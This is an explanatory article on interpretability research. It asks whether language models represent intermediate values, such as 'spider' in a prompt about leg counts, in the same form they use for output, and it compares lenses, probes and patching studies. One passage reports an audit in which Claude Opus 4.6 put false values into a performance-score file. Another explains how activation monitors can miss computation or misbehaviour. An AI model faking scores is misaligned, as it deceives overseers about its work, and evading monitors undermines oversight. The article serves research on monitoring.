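# Do neural networks encode a value differently when they output it and when they compute with it?

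## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often work out results that never appear in what they write. For example, to correctly complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found it in the model's internal activity partway through the computation. When they replaced it there with "ant", the model answered "6".

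The prompt "The animal that spins webs is the" requires the same information, but here the model has to output it. Does the model represent "spider" in the same internal form in both cases?

An *intermediate variable* is a value that a model computes on the way to its answer, such as "spider" in the legs prompt. The variable's *consumed representation* is the encoding that a later internal step takes as input. Its *read-out representation* is the encoding the model uses to produce its output, including any report of the value if someone asks for it. The two representations could be identical or have little in common.

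In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says models could plausibly have represented intermediate concepts in a completely different way from output words, and finds it surprising that tools built from the output work on intermediates at all. Nanda's best explanation is that models reuse concepts. Once a model has recalled "basketball" from the name Michael Jordan, many later computations may use that concept, often to output the word, and it is efficient for them all to share one encoding. This argument is weaker for a concept that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads, because the two circuits could settle on their own format, with little pressure to match the output's.

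### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, the small Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu study in *MicroLens* (2026), has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

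Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. This description owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vectors can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Researchers call the vector in each cell an activation.

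Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block lets a position collect information from earlier positions, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes the MLP unit by unit for a model of the GPT-2 design, which has 3,072 units in each of its twelve layers. Each unit has a read row *w* and a write column *c*, both as long as the residual-stream vector. The unit multiplies *w* with the incoming vector *z* entry by entry and sums the products to get the dot product *w · z*. It then applies a fixed curve φ to the result and adds φ(*w · z*) times *c* to the stream. A unit's output therefore depends only on how far the incoming vector points along *w*.

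In the legs prompt, attention blocks might copy information about "animal", "spins" and "webs" to one position. MLP units that respond to this combination would then add a vector representing spider. Later components that respond to both that vector and the request for a number of legs would add a vector representing eight. Real models spread such a computation over many components and several positions.

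The *unembedding*, which follows the last layer, is a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model normalizes the final vector and takes its dot product with each row to get the scores from which it picks the next token. An MLP unit does the same kind of reading with its read row, so the unembedding can be thought of as one more reader of the residual stream, though it acts only at the end. In the naming prompt, something must have pushed the final vector along the "spider" row by the time the last layer has finished. The legs prompt doesn't require this. It only requires "spider" to be in a form that the components looking up legs can respond to, at the layer where they sit, and the unembedding might not decode that form as "spider".

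### What "the same encoding" can mean

In the most literal sense, a network encodes a value the same way for output and for computation if it uses the same direction for both. Researchers generally suppose that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and they compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zahedi and colleagues compared two directions for each of 203 words: the word's row in the unembedding, and an estimate of the direction at a given layer that most raises the word's score after the remaining layers have run. In Gemma-3-4B the cosine averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So for much of the model's depth, the direction that the output reads is nearly unrelated to the direction that later layers tend to turn into the word. This matters because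 units read their input by taking dot products. If a unit's read row is perpendicular to the "spider" row of the unembedding, adding more of the "spider" row to the unit's input doesn't change the unit's response.

Two encodings can also sit in different layers or at different token positions. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a two-hop question because answering it requires looking up the state and then that state's capital. Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 upward, but at the final token "is" only from layer 23. A model could use a single direction for Texas throughout and still compute with a copy at one layer and position while producing its output from a copy at another. However, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that the layer at which an answer appears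 depends on the readout a researcher chooses. It therefore compares two readouts of the same activation, a linear map from outside the model and the model's own remaining computation.

Encodings can also differ in which later components can read them. Two vectors for "spider" might share a cell, with the leg-lookup components responding to one and only the unembedding responding to the other. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives evidence that models use selective channels of this sort, in which earlier layers write features into subspaces of the residual stream that span only a few directions, and later layers read them from there. A measurement that isn't made in the reading component's terms can miss a real link. Oskin tested whether what one component in the middle of a network writes is related to what the next component in the chain reads. The correlation was −0.02 when the writing was scored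 through the unembedding and the reading in the terms of the reader's own layer, but +0.28 when both were scored in the reader's terms.

An experiment can easily detect one of these differences and miss the others. Tracking "spider" through the layers with the unembedding shows the layer at which it becomes readable to the output, but does not detect a copy that points in a different direction. A low cosine between a vector at layer 10 and a vector at layer 30 may only mean that the model changes how it represents everything between those layers. And two vectors that point in quite different directions can still activate the same unit, because the unit responds to any vector with a large enough component along its read row.

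### Decodable and causally used

Researchers can read an activation or change it. To read one, they use lenses and probes. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer's activation as if it came from the final layer, while the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) first apply a correction specific to that layer. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable, such as which animal a prompt is about, from the activations.

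The main tools for changing activations are patching and steering. Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If pasting a single vector from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, that vector carried the information that made the two answers differ. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour.

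A successful reading shows that a variable is *decodable*, meaning that some reader can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model ever does. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) states that "Decodability is a property of a reader". A variable is *causally used* if changing its encoding changes later computation in the way the variable's meaning predicts. If swapping "spider" for "ant" produces "6", the model was using the variable as an animal, but if the swap produces nonsense, it shows only that the edit broke something. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat going from showing that a component matters to showing what it does as a separate step of inference.

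Even in tiny models, a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe found did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

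That result doesn't quite settle the case against depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the decodable directions do help form the crucial link. Information that seems unused at one point in a network can be used at another. Hu and colleagues point out another reason why a deletion without effect is weak evidence. After researchers remove an attention head, downstream components can partly compensate.

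In the Dallas prompt, Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas", and they made equivalent swaps for other American cities. The model then named the new state's capital in 92 percent of cases. The same kind of swap at the final token, "is", where "Texas" is also readable, produced the new state's capital in at most 8 percent of cases. On the Dallas prompt, this later swap made the model answer "California". The state's encoding at "Dallas" therefore behaves like an input to the next lookup, while its encoding at "is" behaves like a word the model is about to output.

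### What depends on the answer

People who monitor language models mostly read text, including the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Nanda argues that this works as well as it does because hard tasks take more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows, so models benefit from writing down intermediate results. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they need to write down less, and the most concerning steps could be among those left unwritten.

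Reading intermediate results from the activations is the obvious backup, and it has already produced interesting findings. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead put false values in the score file. As it typed them, the J-lens showed the word "manipulation".

The usefulness of such a reading depends on how the two encodings relate. Lenses interpret activations in terms of the model's output. If a model computes with the same encoding it would use to output a value, a lens shows the computation itself. If it doesn't, a *monitor*, a system that reads a model's activations or text during use to flag behaviour of concern, can fail in two ways. It can detect a trace that has no effect on the computation, which Anthropic compares to a scoreboard that tracks a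 game without affecting it. Or it can find nothing because the computation uses an encoding that the lens does not cover. The second failure is probably worse, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that a sufficiently practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass the representations their lens picks out. Repairs have the same weakness. An engineer who edits the readable copy of a bad intermediate result could change what the model reports about its reasoning without changing the reasoning.

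## What the architecture allows and what the weights show

A transformer's design places very few constraints on how a model encodes its intermediate results. Only the last layer has to produce output in a form the unembedding can decode. A small example shows how much the representation a model outputs can therefore differ from the one it computes with, and how a probe can find a third direction that matches neither.

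### An example with three axes

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. At some layer, the model computes a variable *z*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and adds *z* times the vector *w* = (0.2, 1, 1) to the stream. Each axis also carries Gaussian noise with variance 1, and axis 1 carries an unrelated variable with variance 9. The unembedding reads only axis 1, a later layer reads only axis 2, and nothing reads axis 3.

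Applying the unembedding at this layer, as the logit lens does, gives 0.2*z* plus noise with a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. The noise has a standard deviation of about 3.16, about sixteen times the size of the signal. Guessing *z* from the sign of this reading succeeds 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The later layer receives *z* plus noise with a variance of 1, and guessing from the sign of the reading along axis 2 succeeds 84 percent of the time.

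Training a linear probe on this layer will give yet another direction. With Gaussian noise, the most accurate linear probe has weights proportional to the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix times *w*. Because the noise is independent on each axis, this means dividing each entry of *w* by the noise variance on that axis, which gives (0.2/10, 1/1, 1/1) = (0.02, 1, 1).

| Reader | Weights on the axes | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Correct guesses of *z* |
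|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 3.16 | 52.5% |
| Later layer | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Best linear probe | (0.02, 1, 1) | 2.004 | 1.416 | 92.2% |

The probe recovers *z* more accurately than the later layer can because it also uses axis 3, which gets about half of the probe's weight. The model never uses the copy of *z* on that axis. When *z* is +1, subtracting 4 from axis 3 lowers the probe's average score from about +2 to about −2, as if *z* were −1, but doesn't change the later layer's input. An edit along axis 1 doesn't change that input either, although it may well change the word the model outputs.

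The model could still state *z* if asked. The later layer might read *z* from axis 2 and write it along axis 1, where the unembedding would read it. Stating *z* and computing with it would then both start from axis 2, and the logit lens would fail to show *z* only because it skips the layer that writes *z* along axis 1. So the logit lens failing to show a value is not enough to establish that a model has two encodings of it.

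In real models, the unembedding usually has far more rows than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost every direction in the stream has some effect on the logits. But some directions affect them much more than others, and a model can encode a value mostly in directions that have little effect.

### Directions for reading and directions for writing

The example has one direction for writing *z* and other directions for reading it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalize this difference for the model's output. They write λ(*x*) for the final vector the model computes from a text *x*, and γ(*y*) for the unembedding row of a word *y*. The probability of *y* as the next word is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)).

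"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as a factor with two values, such as male and female, that can change while everything else stays the same. Pairs of words that differ only in this factor, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", define the concept. The differences between their unembedding vectors, such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man"), are all positive multiples of one direction γ̄, the concept's *unembedding representation*. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), where λ is the embedding of the context. This is a positive multiple of λ · γ̄, so γ̄ can be used to measure the concept.

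The *embedding representation* λ̄ comes from differences between contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". λ moves in this direction when the concept's probability changes but the probabilities of all concepts that can vary independently of it, such as the language of the text, stay the same. Park and colleagues prove that adding λ̄ to the final vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and its French translation "roi".

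The two directions can differ because λ̄ has to be perpendicular to the unembedding representation of every such independent concept, while γ̄ doesn't. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model male/female lies along (1, 0) in the unembedding and English/French lies along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the final vector would make the output both more female and more French. Changing only the sex requires adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the male/female direction in the unembedding.

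The model's behaviour doesn't determine that angle. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix, and every final vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, preserves the dot products between rows and final vectors, and therefore all the probabilities. But it generally changes the angles between the rows. Since training depends only on the probabilities, Park and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to track meaning. They replace the ordinary dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and prove that it converts each γ̄ into the matching λ̄. If such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, this inner product can be estimated from the unembedding alone. In the simplest version, the conversion is λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding rows. This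 has the same form as the best probe in the three-axis example, with the spread of the vocabulary in place of the noise.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The French/Spanish direction, found only from word pairs, also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones. Adding the converted male/female direction after "Long live the" changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen".

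Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but that is weaker evidence than the Wikipedia test, which could easily have failed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular anyway.

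Both of these directions belong to the output, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work. Their result still matters for comparing how a model states a value with how it computes with one, because the best directions for reading and writing can be far apart even for a single reader. If a researcher finds one direction for "spider" by reading it through the unembedding, and another by looking for the edit that changes the number of legs, a low cosine between them doesn't show that the model has two formats. It would be fairer to compare two read directions, or two write directions, at the same layer.

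### Reasons to share one format

The architecture permits separate formats, but training might still favour a common one. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" the model can't predict which fact about him will be needed, so it looks up many at once, and later positions retrieve the relevant ones. Many other players' names also lead to "basketball". If a hundred circuits wrote that concept and fifty read it, separate formats could require up to 5,000 pairwise conventions, while a consistent direction at each layer would require one. Nanda compares this to good code, in which modules exchange data through clear interfaces. Because some of the circuits output the word, later layers must also be able to turn the common direction into "basketball".

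Nanda also suggests that the output could act as a tiebreaker. The circuits have to use the same direction, but it hardly matters which, and each training example may push them in a somewhat arbitrary one. If these pushes lean even slightly towards the word's output direction, that part accumulates while the rest mostly cancels. Suppose each update consists of a random step of length 1 plus a step of 0.1 in the output direction. After 10,000 updates, the random steps add up to a length of about 100, while the small steps add up to 1,000. This assumes that the random steps are independent. If many circuits consistently push towards some other direction, that direction accumulates as well.

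Even if Nanda is right, the match with words can only be approximate. Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no single token for 22, but they probably have a direction for it when it comes up during a calculation.

### Reasons to keep formats apart

A transformer has plenty of room for private channels, which Nanda's argument leaves open and which each connect a single writing circuit to a single reading one. Oskin found that the GPT-2-style model uses only about a quarter of the width of its residual stream, and the same quarter at every depth. A random direction could therefore carry a signal from one newly installed component to another with no other component set up to read it. Oskin used this to build a working circuit across two layers by hand, which shows that private channels can work but not that training produces them.

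Sharing a format with the output can also interfere with prediction. In the legs prompt, the model should output "8", so keeping "spider" in the direction that the unembedding reads raises the score of a wrong answer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes prediction as a signal-to-noise problem, where the signal is the chosen token's lead over its competitors and the noise is any other content that reduces that lead. According to that analysis, the rest of the stream's content avoids interfering because of its orientation, not because it is small.

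Engineers can also build the separation into the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a transformer with two streams, a scratchpad for computation and a protected ledger for the answer. A gate controls how much each layer copies from the scratchpad to the ledger, and by the end of training the unembedding reads only the ledger. An ordinary transformer uses one stream for both purposes, so it can separate them only by using different directions within that stream.

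There is some evidence that ordinary models do this for their predictions. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, the residual stream doesn't carry the predicted token until layer eight. Before that, the stream's alignment with the token's output direction is negative. The last few layers write the prediction into that direction, and Oskin concludes that the model doesn't use the output directions as scratch space. This evidence concerns only the next token, though, and an intermediate result such as "spider" could behave differently.

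### Do models prepare values for later tokens?

An older, related debate was about why a model's state at one token often contains information about tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguished two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things at one token because they will help later, even if they are useless for predicting the next token. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. Pre-cached values are natural candidates for a separate format, because they aren't needed for the output at the current token.

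To tell the explanations apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens could not influence what the model learned to compute at earlier ones. In their first task, a two-layer transformer read a sequence of random numbers and had to output, at each position, either the current number *x* or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The easy way to get the sum is to compute each sine as its number arrives and store it. When one position in ten, on average, required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

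The ordinary model's final layer looks a lot like the three-axis example. The sum needed for the output lay along one direction. The sine of the current number, which only later positions could use, lay along other directions, and the unembedding discarded it. So training can produce separate directions for a value the model outputs and a value it keeps, at least when the task requires the model to keep something it must not output.

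Ordinary text requires much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of what GPT-2 took from earlier positions was therefore breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards, so the near-absence of pre-caching in GPT-2 is weak evidence about the models people use now.

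In 2026, Oskin removed everything a model computed at one position except the few dozen components that carried its prediction there. This hurt the model's predictions over the next 512 tokens about as much as keeping the same number of random components, and Oskin concludes that the removed components were not mainly storing information for later. The comparison can't quite show that, because both versions remove nearly everything, including anything the model had stored. Better evidence for the conclusion is that the loss on the next sixteen tokens rose by only about 0.09.

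### Where components write, and how training changes it

The weights offer a more direct test of whether components write in the output's directions. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) define the *prediction subspace* as the span of the 50 directions to which the unembedding responds most strongly. To measure how much of a weight matrix lies in this subspace, they project the matrix onto it and divide the sum of the projection's squared entries by that of the original matrix. They then divide this share by the share that a randomly oriented matrix would have. A score of 1 means the matrix has no preference for the output's main directions, and a score of 2 means it has twice the random share.

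For the matrices that write to the residual stream in Pythia-410M, the score was 1.00 at training step 16 and 1.05 at step 256. It peaked at 2.52 at step 1,000, then declined to 1.30 by the final step (143,000). The stream has 1,024 dimensions, so these scores correspond to about 12 percent of the matrices' squared weight at the peak and 6 percent at the end. Two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B, showed the same rise and decline, and OLMo-2-1B finished at 1.03, almost exactly the random level.

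The training signal explains the timing. At the top of the network, each example pushes the final vector towards the unembedding row of the correct token and away from the rows of tokens that the model wrongly favoured. Layers further down receive this push after the layers above have transformed it. Ruscio and Thompson measured how much the main directions of the push at the writing matrices overlap with the prediction subspace. In Pythia-410M, the overlap peaked at 0.242 at step 1,000, five times the random level, and then fell most of the way back. Nanda's tiebreaker would therefore have had most of its influence early in training, though a convention that developed in the circuits then could have lasted.

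Later training affects reading and writing differently. Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 pairs of models before and after the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Changes to the attention matrices that determine where the model attends favoured the directions in which each layer's input varies most, with an average score of 2.08. Changes to the writing matrices scored only 1.10 against the prediction subspace, even though the training signal was clear. In OLMo-2-1B, just 50 of 2,048 directions held between 43 and 59 percent of the signal's variance, depending on the checkpoint and the training method, but those directions barely overlapped the output's main ones. So after the early phase, most of what components learn to write lies outside the directions that dominate the output.

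They may still write in a format related to words, because the prediction subspace contains only the output's 50 strongest directions, while the unembedding matrix has a row for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. When Ruscio and Thompson averaged the unembedding rows of a set of target words, 52 percent of the result, measured by squared length, lay outside the subspace. They also found that halving the writing matrices' component along such an average at every layer made the target words 20 to 30 times less likely in two base models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Because the edit included the last layers, where the model writes its answer, this result doesn't show which directions the model computes in.

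Their activation measurements suggest more overlap. At the median layer of the transformers they tested, about 15 to 16 percent of the activations' squared length lay in the prediction subspace, compared with 1.6 percent in an untrained transformer. Activations in the middle of a trained network are therefore far from random with respect to the output, although at least five sixths of their squared length lies outside the prediction subspace.

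### How much of a written direction reaches the output

A component in the middle of the network could also write a value in a direction unlike the output direction, and later layers could rotate it to match. Oskin measured how much of a written direction remains at the unembedding. About a tenth remains when a component writes before the second layer, and up to eight tenths remains when it writes in the last third of the network. A value written late therefore mostly keeps its direction, and if the unembedding can't read that direction, another component has to rewrite the value before the model can output it.

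Part of the change between layers is unrelated to the value itself. Oskin fitted a single fixed matrix to predict each layer's output from its input, regardless of the text. It accounted for 74 percent of what a layer adds to the stream, and most of that was rotation. When Oskin replaced one layer's entire output with the matrix's prediction, the model chose the same next token in a median of 92 percent of cases. This rotation of the whole stream is one reason cosines between distant layers are hard to interpret.

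The turning also makes the unembedding a poor guide to what the middle layers respond to. Oskin tried to predict from an MLP unit's read row which eight of 512 common tokens would activate the unit most. Comparing the read row with the unembedding identified 7 percent of them, against 1.6 percent by chance. Oskin then made a separate set of token vectors for each layer by placing each token in a range of contexts and averaging the vectors that arrived at the layer. Comparing the same read rows with these averages identified 58.9 percent. The test used tokens that were present in the text, and a "spider" that the model has inferred might reach the same units in another form.

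### Which directions later layers amplify

The measurements so far mostly compare weights with the unembedding directions. The J-lens assigns each token a different direction at each layer, the one that on average most increases the model's tendency to output that token now or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues test whether later components are set up to read these J-lens vectors. They feed a vector of length 1 into the next layer's MLP block, measure the length of the output, and divide it by the typical output length for random directions.

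This *MLP gain* was close to 1 in roughly the first third of the model. For J-lens vectors, it rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual MLP units write, it stayed near 1 throughout. Middle-layer MLP blocks thus respond about ten times as strongly to directions associated with outputting a word as to random ones, well before the model produces any output. One would expect this if Nanda is right about a shared format.

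The result is partly built into the method, though. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction in which a small change affects the output, so later layers must respond to it. The test also feeds in each vector alone, while in real use it is mixed with everything else in the stream, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that the gain may then be different. They repeated the measurement with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. The features most closely aligned with J-lens vectors had the highest gain, and in some layers it exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. They take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

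For each attention head, the researchers also measured how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors between tokens and whether each vector's output resembles that vector more than the others. The top one percent of heads on both measures stood out clearly. No comparable group appeared when they randomly rotated all the vectors together, which preserves the angles between them and changes only their orientation relative to the weights.

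Gurnee and colleagues then switched these heads off. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the J-lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. In another experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It reported the concept 54 percent of the time with these heads on and 9 percent with them off. These results show that the heads matter for stating what is in the activations, but neither experiment tests whether a computation such as looking up a number of legs depends on them.

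### From the weights to a single computation

These figures are all averages over many directions or whole matrices, but a given step may involve very few components. Oskin found that a median of eight of the model's 46,080 components were enough to reproduce its prediction at a position. If eight components that look up legs shared a private direction for "spider", the average over the writing matrices would hardly change. A matrix with a score near 1 could also contain a few components that write exactly along the output's "spider" direction.

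Weights can also suggest a connection that doesn't exist. Oskin used two scores to predict which tokens activate a given MLP unit. The first credited earlier components whose output lies along the unit's read row, and the second credited components that read the same things as the unit, whether or not they send it anything. The two scores ranked the tokens about equally well. Oskin could tell them apart only by deleting 24 randomly chosen earlier components and measuring how the unit's responses changed. Only the first score tracked those changes.

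## Reading intermediate layers as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It can show whether "spider" is present in a single run of the legs prompt, whereas measurements on weights average over everything a model might do. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses each transform the activation differently, but all then apply the model's unembedding, so they can only show values that have a word of their own.

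### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*. If *h* is the activation at some layer, norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(*h*)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. This is what the model would predict if none of the remaining layers added anything.

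In OpenAI's GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or words that were only the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top. When the text ended in "an aut", for instance, an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive".

One of nostalgebraist's examples already showed that a model can have access to a value that the lens misses. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position of that prediction, the lens showed the word only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept it somewhere to copy it. At the position of the first "plasma", the word still ranked unusually high.

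The logit lens relies on "spider" having the same direction at every layer as in the unembedding. A network could instead rotate its residual stream at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would then produce nonsense. *interpreting GPT* suggests two reasons why models don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving a vector unchanged is easier than rotating it. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

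### The tuned lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(*Ah* + *b*)),

where *A* is a matrix and *b* a vector, with a separate pair for each layer. They trained each pair on ordinary text, leaving the model itself unchanged. The training loss is the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones at the same position, a measure of how badly one distribution matches another. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did, and causal experiments suggested that it relied on features similar to those the model uses.

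The tuned lens makes almost no assumption about how an intermediate value relates to the output, so it can use anything in the activation that helps to predict the next token. But on the legs prompt, where the model outputs "8", any probability the lens assigns to "spider" increases its training loss.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with an average derivative. Suppose someone nudges the activation at position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions. If the nudge is tiny, the change in the final vector at position *t′* is simply a matrix times the nudge. This matrix is the Jacobian, ∂*h*_final(*t′*)/∂*h*(*t*). For each layer, the J-lens uses a single matrix *J*, the average of these Jacobians over many prompts,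 over all positions *t*, and over the same and all later positions *t′* ≥ *t*. It then computes

softmax(W_U norm(*Jh*)).

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's J-Lens* explains how to compute *J* with backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained. A forward run through the model records the activations. A backward run then starts with a 1 at coordinate *i* of the final vector at every position, and a 0 at all other coordinates. The gradient that reaches a given layer, averaged over positions, is row *i* of that layer's *J* for this prompt. A model whose vectors have 2,560 numbers therefore needs 2,560 backward runs per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average *J* over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediates. Once *J* has been computed, reading an activation takes one extra matrix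 multiplication.

The rows of W_U*J* are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. If *J* is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. The J-lens uses one matrix per layer for all contexts, so it lets a word's direction change from layer to layer but assumes that the change is roughly the same in every context. By construction, the J-lens finds a read-out representation, but its definition doesn't settle whether the components that look up legs also read from that representation.

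### J-space

A model's vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole space. Membership in their span then doesn't distinguish one activation from another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define *J-space* as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually set *k* to 25 or less. For *k* = 1, J-space would be a set of rays, one for each token. For *k* = 2, it would also include the flat wedge between every pair of rays. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which an algorithm approximates by adding one vector at a time.

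The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary but based on a measurement. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding a J-lens vector improved the reconstruction of an activation more than adding a random vector did, up to about 25 vectors. The J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percent of the activation's variance beyond what random vectors explained, so at least 90 percent of the activity in these layers lies outside J-space. Much of that activity seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as whether a digit begins a page range in a citation, but these measurements alone don't rule out a second encoding of "spider" there.

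### Finding intermediates that the model doesn't state

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The sets were two-step factual questions, passages that evoke a concept without naming it, prompts in other languages, arithmetic problems, the first lines of rhyming couplets, and misspelled words. Every intermediate concept was a single token, and the researchers chose in advance the position where they would look for it.

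Three tests compared the lenses. The first measured how often the intermediate was among a lens's top *k* words at any layer, combining the results for many values of *k*. The second measured how much the output changed when the lens's direction for the intermediate was removed from the activations. The third exchanged that direction for another concept's and checked whether the model gave the answer that the new concept implied.

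| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate | Second | Last | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of removing its direction (two-step questions) | About half the J-lens's | About half the J-lens's | Largest |
| Swaps that give the implied answer | Fewer | Fewer | Most, in three sizes of model |
| Predicting the model's next token | Second at most depths | Best at every depth | Last at most depths |

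The J-lens was modestly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates on two-step questions and evoked concepts, and substantially better on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost no intermediates on evoked concepts and couplets. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token has little to do with the content.

The removal test somewhat favours the J-lens, because the method picks its vectors for their effect on the output. The swap test is harder to pass by accident, because the output has to change to one particular answer. The success of the swap test suggests that the direction a model would use to state a concept is at least close to the one it computes with.

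The three lenses gave different readings on a prompt with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38 percent of the way through the model onward, with "Mars" further down its list at some layers.

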